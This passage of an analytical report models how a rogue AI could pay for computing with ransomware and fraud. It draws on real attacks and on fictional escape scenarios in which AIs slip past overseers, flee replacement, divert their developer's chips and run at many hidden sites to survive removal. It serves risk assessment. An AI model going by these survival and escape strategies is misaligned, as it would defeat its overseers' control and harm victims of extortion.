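Fraud is a larger and steadier market than ransomware. In email payment fraud, criminals pose as a supplier or senior manager and persuade an employee to send money to the wrong account. The FBI's *2024 Internet Crime Report* lists $2.77 billion in losses from this type of fraud and about $13.7 billion from online fraud of every kind. Most of the victims who reported these losses were American, so the worldwide totals are certainly higher, although banks recover some of the money before criminals can spend it.

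The next table applies the formula to each crime, with 60% left after costs and chips at $21,900 a year.

| Source of income | Money per year | Actor's share | Chips supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, 2025 | $820 million | 25% | 5,600 |
| Email payment fraud, 2024 | $2.77 billion | 25% | 19,000 |
| All online fraud, 2024 | $13.7 billion | 5% | 19,000 |
| All online fraud, 2024 | $13.7 billion | 25% | 94,000 |
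| North Korean thefts, 2025 | $2 billion | 100% | 55,000 |
| North Korean thefts, 2026, minus the frozen $2.8 billion | $4.6 billion | 100% | 126,000 |

A 25% share of all online fraud is extremely unlikely, because thousands of separate groups commit it in many languages. Even 5% would make the AI one of the largest fraudsters in the world. The 60% figure for email payment fraud is probably too high as well, because the money arrives in bank accounts. An AI can't open these in its own name, so it would have to pay people to receive the money and forward it.

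Fraud does suit an AI in other respects. Much of the work consists of long conversations with victims, and an open-weight agent costs at most a few dollars an hour. Fraud is also where Hughes and colleagues found criminals getting some real use out of AI. An AI that took a quarter of ransomware income and 5% of online fraud income could support about 24,000 chips, well over METR's threshold of 10,000.

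The ceiling therefore depends heavily on which crime the actor chooses, but it is low by the industry's standards in every case. Even 126,000 chips would be about a quarter of one per cent of the 52 million H100-equivalents that the world may have at the end of 2026.

### A scenario that has come due

The *Rogue Replication Timeline* describes such a reinvestment loop in detail, with dates. It is a fictional scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress. In the scenario, a developer releases a capable open-weight model in mid-2026. Some people run it carelessly, and others deliberately send out copies with some starting cryptocurrency and instructions to earn money and copy themselves. The copies spend most of their earnings on more computing.

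By November 2026, about 100,000 copies are running without human oversight. About 70% of them focus on making money, legally and illegally, and many still send part of it to the people who launched them. Another 20% carry out government-funded cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% aim to cause destruction. Governments can't remove them all without shutting down most data centres, so they target the most harmful first. The number of copies reaches about a million in early 2027.

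November 2026 has passed, and there is no public evidence of a self-funding population of AI systems of anything like this size. But several things the scenario relies on have happened. Capable open-weight models are available to anyone, and attackers run them in software that hacks with little supervision. Martin reported in September that AI models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, usually by simple methods such as reusing exposed credentials. This makes it harder to agree with Hughes and colleagues, who call scenarios of AI breaking out and seizing resources "effectively science fiction".

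In the known criminal cases, a person is still in charge. People chose the target and set up the servers in the JadePuffer attack, and the NCSC describes the users of Artex and similar programs as human attackers with better tools. A criminal who owns a profitable agent has an obvious reason to keep it under control, because it may otherwise spend the profits on itself. The scenario may understate how strongly this discourages criminals from letting copies loose.

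A few self-funding systems could easily exist without anyone knowing, but a hundred thousand would be harder to miss because they would need a lot of money. Under the central assumptions about newer chips, running an agent all year costs about $3,800, so the 70,000 money-earners would need to spend about $260 million a year on computing. If 60% of their income were left after other costs, they would have to bring in about $440 million a year. If it all came from ransomware, total ransom income would have to be about 50% higher than in 2025. Nothing published for the first three quarters of 2026 points to an increase of that size, though money from legal work or small frauds would be harder to notice.

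The scenario's next step, a million copies, would cost about $3.8 billion a year to run at the same rate. The copies would have to earn over $6 billion, more than seven times what ransomware brought in during 2025. In the discussion below the scenario, the author puts the limit on the population at a few million copies at most, because a model with roughly human abilities needs so much computing. The formula suggests that money would limit growth well before that, unless the copies found a great deal of honest work or became very successful at fraud.

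## Whether a small share of computing power means little influence

An AI funded only by ransomware would control a small and shrinking share of the world's computing power. According to the niche-player argument, it would therefore have little influence of any kind. This follows if influence depends on having more computing power than everyone else, but not if the AI only needs enough for a particular task.

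### Competing with better models

A small share of computing power would mean little influence, the argument goes, because a rogue AI would have to compete for everything it needs. Banks, software companies and other criminals want the same chips. Many of them use frontier models, which do more valuable work per chip, so they can pay higher rents than an AI running an older open-weight model. The best models also keep getting more expensive to host, and a small operator gets none of a large data centre's economies of scale.

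On this view, a model's ability matters only relative to its rivals' ability. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could probably have made its owner rich in 2011, when no other program could write a convincing page of text. A business built on GPT-3 today would quickly lose its customers to competitors with newer models. A weak rogue AI would be in the same position, and some of its competitors would have government funding.

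Some people who think rogue AIs would be very hard to shut down accept much of this. They expect such an AI to find sellers who ask few questions, but not to compete with companies that have far more chips. They also expect its access to chips to get worse as suppliers become more careful about who gets the newest ones.

The argument about rent is weak for a small operation, though, because ransomware can earn much more per chip than the chip costs to rent. Under the central assumptions about agents, an AI could carry out as many attacks as Qilin with about 110 newer chips. If the attacks brought in $80 million a year after other costs, each chip would earn about $80 an hour, compared with rent of $6 an hour. Even if that estimate is five times too high, the AI could outbid most customers for its first hundred chips.

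Competition for victims is a bigger problem. A criminal with a better model may reach the same companies first, and software makers with frontier models may fix the flaws the AI exploits. How much this matters depends on how far behind the AI's model is. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautions that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps in ability seen in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

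The gap in general ability is similar. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, would be the strongest open model if its developer released the weights as planned. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI commentator Zvi judged that it was at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six. He added that models now improve more in a month than they used to.

A few months' difference between models can be decisive against a well-defended target, as the gap between OpenAI's successive models on AISI's Zero Energy network showed. But an attacker breaking into a company has to beat only that company's defences, which can be years out of date.

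### The Change Healthcare attack

Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies, hospitals and insurers. In February 2024, the ransomware group ALPHV attacked it. The American Hospital Association (2024) called this the most significant cyberattack on the US health care system in history.

The attackers did not need an advanced technique. *UnitedHealth CEO confirms company paid $22 million ransom in heated Senate hearing*, in The Record, reports that UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, blamed a server that lacked multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. UnitedHealth had bought Change about two years earlier and was still modernising its systems. The attack also locked the backups, so the company had to build a new technical environment.

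UnitedHealth paid the $22 million ransom, but the attack cost the company more than that, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Form 8-K* (2025), its report to investors on the year's results.

| | Amount | Multiple of the ransom |
|---|---|---|
| Ransom | $22 million | 1 |
| Revenue lost through disruption | $867 million | 39 |
| Direct response costs | $2.22 billion | 101 |
| **Total reported impact** | **$3.09 billion** | **140** |
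| Loans to care providers | $9.03 billion | 411 |

The loans give an idea of how much money had stopped moving, though they are not a loss, and borrowers had repaid half of them by the end of the year. One senator put the backlog of unpaid claims at more than $14 billion, and another said hospitals in Tennessee had nine weeks of claims waiting. Witty told the Senate in written testimony that pharmacists had to submit claims by hand and that a rural medical practice struggled to pay its staff.

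UnitedHealth's total excludes any losses to hospitals, pharmacies and patients, and it was not final for almost a year. Healthcare Dive reports that the company first expected costs of $1.6 billion and raised the estimate to $2.9 billion in October. The number of people affected also rose, to about 192.7 million, according to *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million* in Becker's Hospital Review.

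ALPHV did the damage before it received any of the ransom, and the ransom would have bought very little computing. An AI that kept 80% of it could rent about 670 H100s for a year at $3 an hour each, or roughly one in every 78,000 of the H100-equivalents the world may have at the end of 2026.

However, the attack gave ALPHV very little lasting power. The group shut down within weeks, and the ransom was less than 1% of what the attack cost UnitedHealth. That cost was about 0.8% of UnitedHealth's revenue, which reached a record $400.3 billion that year. The company's net profit fell by $8 billion, but the largest cause was an $8.3 billion loss on selling its South American businesses. The attack reduced profit by $2.4 billion after tax.

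A loss of 140 times the ransom is also far from typical. Gangs named more than 5,000 victims on leak sites in 2024, and few of those attacks can have done harm on this scale. A top group's $100 million income therefore does not imply $14 billion of damage a year. The Change Healthcare attack was unusually damaging because so many organisations depended on the company and could not quickly replace it.

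### Jaguar Land Rover and the damage that earns nothing

The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in late August 2025 also harmed other businesses. The company's British factories, which usually make about 1,000 vehicles a day, stopped production until October. *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (Hallam, 2025) reports an estimated cost to the British economy of £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), with more than 5,000 organisations affected. Some small suppliers sold almost entirely to Jaguar Land Rover, and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan largely to help suppliers.

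The estimate comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit funded by the insurance industry. The centre modelled the losses and put them between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion, according to Wells (2025). The estimate includes lost business at the company and its suppliers and the cost of rebuilding computer systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*.

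Britain's statistics office, the ONS, found that vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6% in September 2025, which took 0.17 percentage points off the country's output that month. The economy shrank by 0.1%, so it would probably have grown slightly if vehicle production had held steady. The industry was also restructuring its commercial vehicle plants, so the attack was not the only cause of the fall.

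Nobody has published a ransom figure for Jaguar Land Rover, and the attackers may have earned nothing. The Cyber Monitoring Centre expects the most harmful future attacks to stop operations rather than steal data. Ransomware gangs, however, have been moving toward data theft. The 2026 thefts from law firms cost some firms a lot of money but did not stop any factories.

Income is a poor guide to how much harm an actor can do. A gang that wants to be paid has to offer a working decryption tool and leave the victim able to raise the money. An actor that wanted only to do damage could skip the negotiation and permanently destroy the backups. But it would still need money for its own computing, and a reputation for destroying data would make its other victims less likely to pay.

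### What cheaper models change

Models may become so cheap to run that scale matters much less. At half a byte per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on a single H100. One with 7 billion weights takes up 3.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card. If a model that small could break into computers and copy itself, it could spread like a computer worm, running on its victims' machines without any need to rent computing power.

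The models that do well at hacking today are far larger than that and need at least a whole server. The abilities an AI needs to survive alone may also depend on size, in which case small models would remain too weak. But developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing, and nobody has shown where that improvement stops.

A rogue AI can become more dangerous even as its share of the world's computing shrinks, because cheaper models reduce the budget needed to reach a fixed goal, such as breaking into a company with an unpatched server or keeping a hundred copies running. Cheaper models don't improve the AI's position relative to its competitors, since they benefit too. If the cost of a task falls by nine-tenths, the AI can do ten times as much for the same money, and so can OpenAI.

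This assumes that the goal stays fixed. If defenders also use cheaper models to find and repair their weaknesses, the attacker has to keep improving just to remain as effective. The Change Healthcare attack is a reason to doubt that all defenders will keep up. Multifactor authentication was an ordinary precaution long before 2024, and Witty told senators that Change's older technology was typical of many small and medium-sized health care organisations. OpenAI may have over a million chips, but a fix found with them doesn't protect a hospital that hasn't installed it.

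### How much computing each kind of power needs

"Power" can mean doing damage, surviving attempts at removal, or outcompeting the leading developers. These require such different amounts of computing that one answer can't cover them all.

| Kind of power | Chips needed | Share of the world's 52 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Doing serious damage | 8 to 80 | 0.00002% to 0.0002% |
| Surviving removal, with 100 separate sites | 800 to 8,000 | 0.0015% to 0.015% |
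| Outcompeting the leading developers | about 5 million | about 10% |

Doing damage with an AI model takes one to ten servers of eight chips each, depending on the model's size. Human gangs have done billions of dollars of damage without any AI chips, so the minimum share of computing power is effectively zero. More chips would let an actor attack more places at once, but its skill and choice of target matter more.

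Whether an AI could survive attempts to remove it depends on how many separate places it runs in and how much those places have in common. Running Kimi K2.6 on one server at each of a hundred sites would cost about $21 million a year at $3 per chip-hour. A larger model with five terabytes of weights might need ten servers per site, which would raise the cost to $210 million. An AI with a top ransomware group's income would have about $80 million after other costs, enough for the smaller model but not for the larger one.

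A hundred sites would not be much safer than one if they all paid through the same launderer or had the same software flaw. Keeping them different takes work, and every extra account, payment and accomplice gives investigators another lead. Governments may find it easier to interfere with an AI's purchases of computing than with its crimes. But many sellers rent out servers with hardly any identity checks, and countries would have to tighten the rules together.

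LockBit lost most of its income after the police operation, which is somewhat encouraging for the authorities. An AI that lost as much might have to close most of its sites, but it could then wait on a few cheap servers until conditions improved.

Governments could take more drastic action. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI built to fight the rogue one. It considers these options for an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. All three could cause a great deal of harm and might not work. Governments would be unlikely to use them to remove a few hundred servers engaged in extortion, so staying small might help an AI survive.

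*Outcompeting the leading developers* is different because it depends on the share itself. OpenAI had about 11% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. An AI with a top ransomware group's income could rent about 3,000 H100s, so it would have had to use each one about 580 times as productively to match OpenAI's 1.74 million. It might discover a better way to train models, but OpenAI's researchers, who also have AI systems helping them, might find the same method and could then apply it on hundreds of times as many chips.

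The niche-player argument therefore holds for outcompeting developers but not for doing damage. It holds only partly for survival, which a top ransomware group's income could pay for but would not guarantee.

### An AI inside a leading company

All four premises of the argument concern computing that an actor buys with criminal income. Even if they are all correct, they don't apply to an AI that gets its chips some other way, such as by taking over computing inside the company that built it.

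An AI that diverted just one per cent of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 would have had about 17,400 H100-equivalents, nearly six times as many as it could have rented with a top ransomware group's income. Renting that many at $3 an hour each would cost about $460 million a year, but the AI would pay nothing because OpenAI would already be paying for the power, cooling and repairs.

In one fictional scenario by writers on AI risk, an AI called U3 gets past the systems that oversee it at a leading company, and some copies escape onto the internet unnoticed. They work closely with the U3 still inside the company, which writes almost all of the company's code. U3 continues to improve mainly on the company's chips, so the escaped copies don't have to earn enough to train a successor.

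In a proposed continuation of *AI 2027*, the AI Agent-4 escapes after discovering that its developer plans to replace it with a safer model, and the developer notices. Agent-4 might then keep quiet to avoid provoking a worldwide shutdown of AI chips, and try to build its successor elsewhere. But it would lose access to the developer's data centres, which would probably delay the successor, so an AI that wants a lot of computing power has a good reason not to escape.

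Money matters less in two other scenarios than in the niche-player argument. In one, an AI called Clippy pays for its early computing with a cryptocurrency scheme, then exploits a flaw in the Linux kernel to take over a billion devices. In the other, fairly weak AI systems leak onto the internet and behave like intelligent malware. They have very little computing of their own and never come to dominate, but their attacks help persuade governments to nationalise computing and telecommunications.

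These stories are not evidence that any of this is likely, because their writers chose how capable the AI would be and how badly its overseers would perform. They are useful for tracing where an AI's computing power comes from, and in the most dangerous versions almost none of it comes from earnings.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides some evidence about the early steps. It found that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started small deployments without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

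A company can cut off access to its own chips much faster than police can find rented servers in a dozen countries. An AI diverting those chips would keep its access only until someone noticed and acted. A small diversion might be hard to notice because research chips are often idle. One large enough to train a frontier model would be much more conspicuous, unless the AI could pass it off as work the company had asked for.

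A company that lets an AI write its code and run its experiments has already given it the use of a large amount of computing power. If the AI used that work to influence how the next model behaved, its influence could grow without diverting any computing power. Measuring how much computing power the AI had stolen would miss this influence.

### An AI with a state behind it

A state could also give an AI buildings, electricity, legal identities and protection from foreign police, which criminal income can't easily buy. If a state had a tenth of the world's computing power, about China's share, and gave an AI 1% of that, the AI would have around 52,000 H100-equivalents. Renting that many at $3 an hour each would cost about $1.4 billion a year, more than victims have paid ransomware gangs in any year on record.

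An AI that follows a government's orders is a weapon under human control, so it is not a rogue actor. The comparison fails in a more worrying way if officials wrongly believe they are in control, or if they knowingly bargain with an AI because they fear a rival will do so first. In the U3 scenario, the AI gives itself to spies, who presumably think they have stolen it.

State backing would make it harder for other countries to respond. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants found they needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. A country might hesitate to strike servers on another state's territory, or it might retaliate against a state that had nothing to do with the attack.

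Governments already struggle to identify human attackers. After the Jaguar Land Rover attack, British officials hinted at hostile states such as Russia without giving specifics, according to Hallam. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports a link to Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a loose collective of hackers. An AI with few chips could do a great deal of harm if a government mistook its attack for one by another government.

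The sponsor would also have power over the AI. It could cut the electricity, copy the model or demand work in return for more chips. An AI that depended on one state would be easier for that state to remove than one running at a hundred rented sites. But the sponsor might be reluctant to remove an AI it had come to rely on for its own defence.
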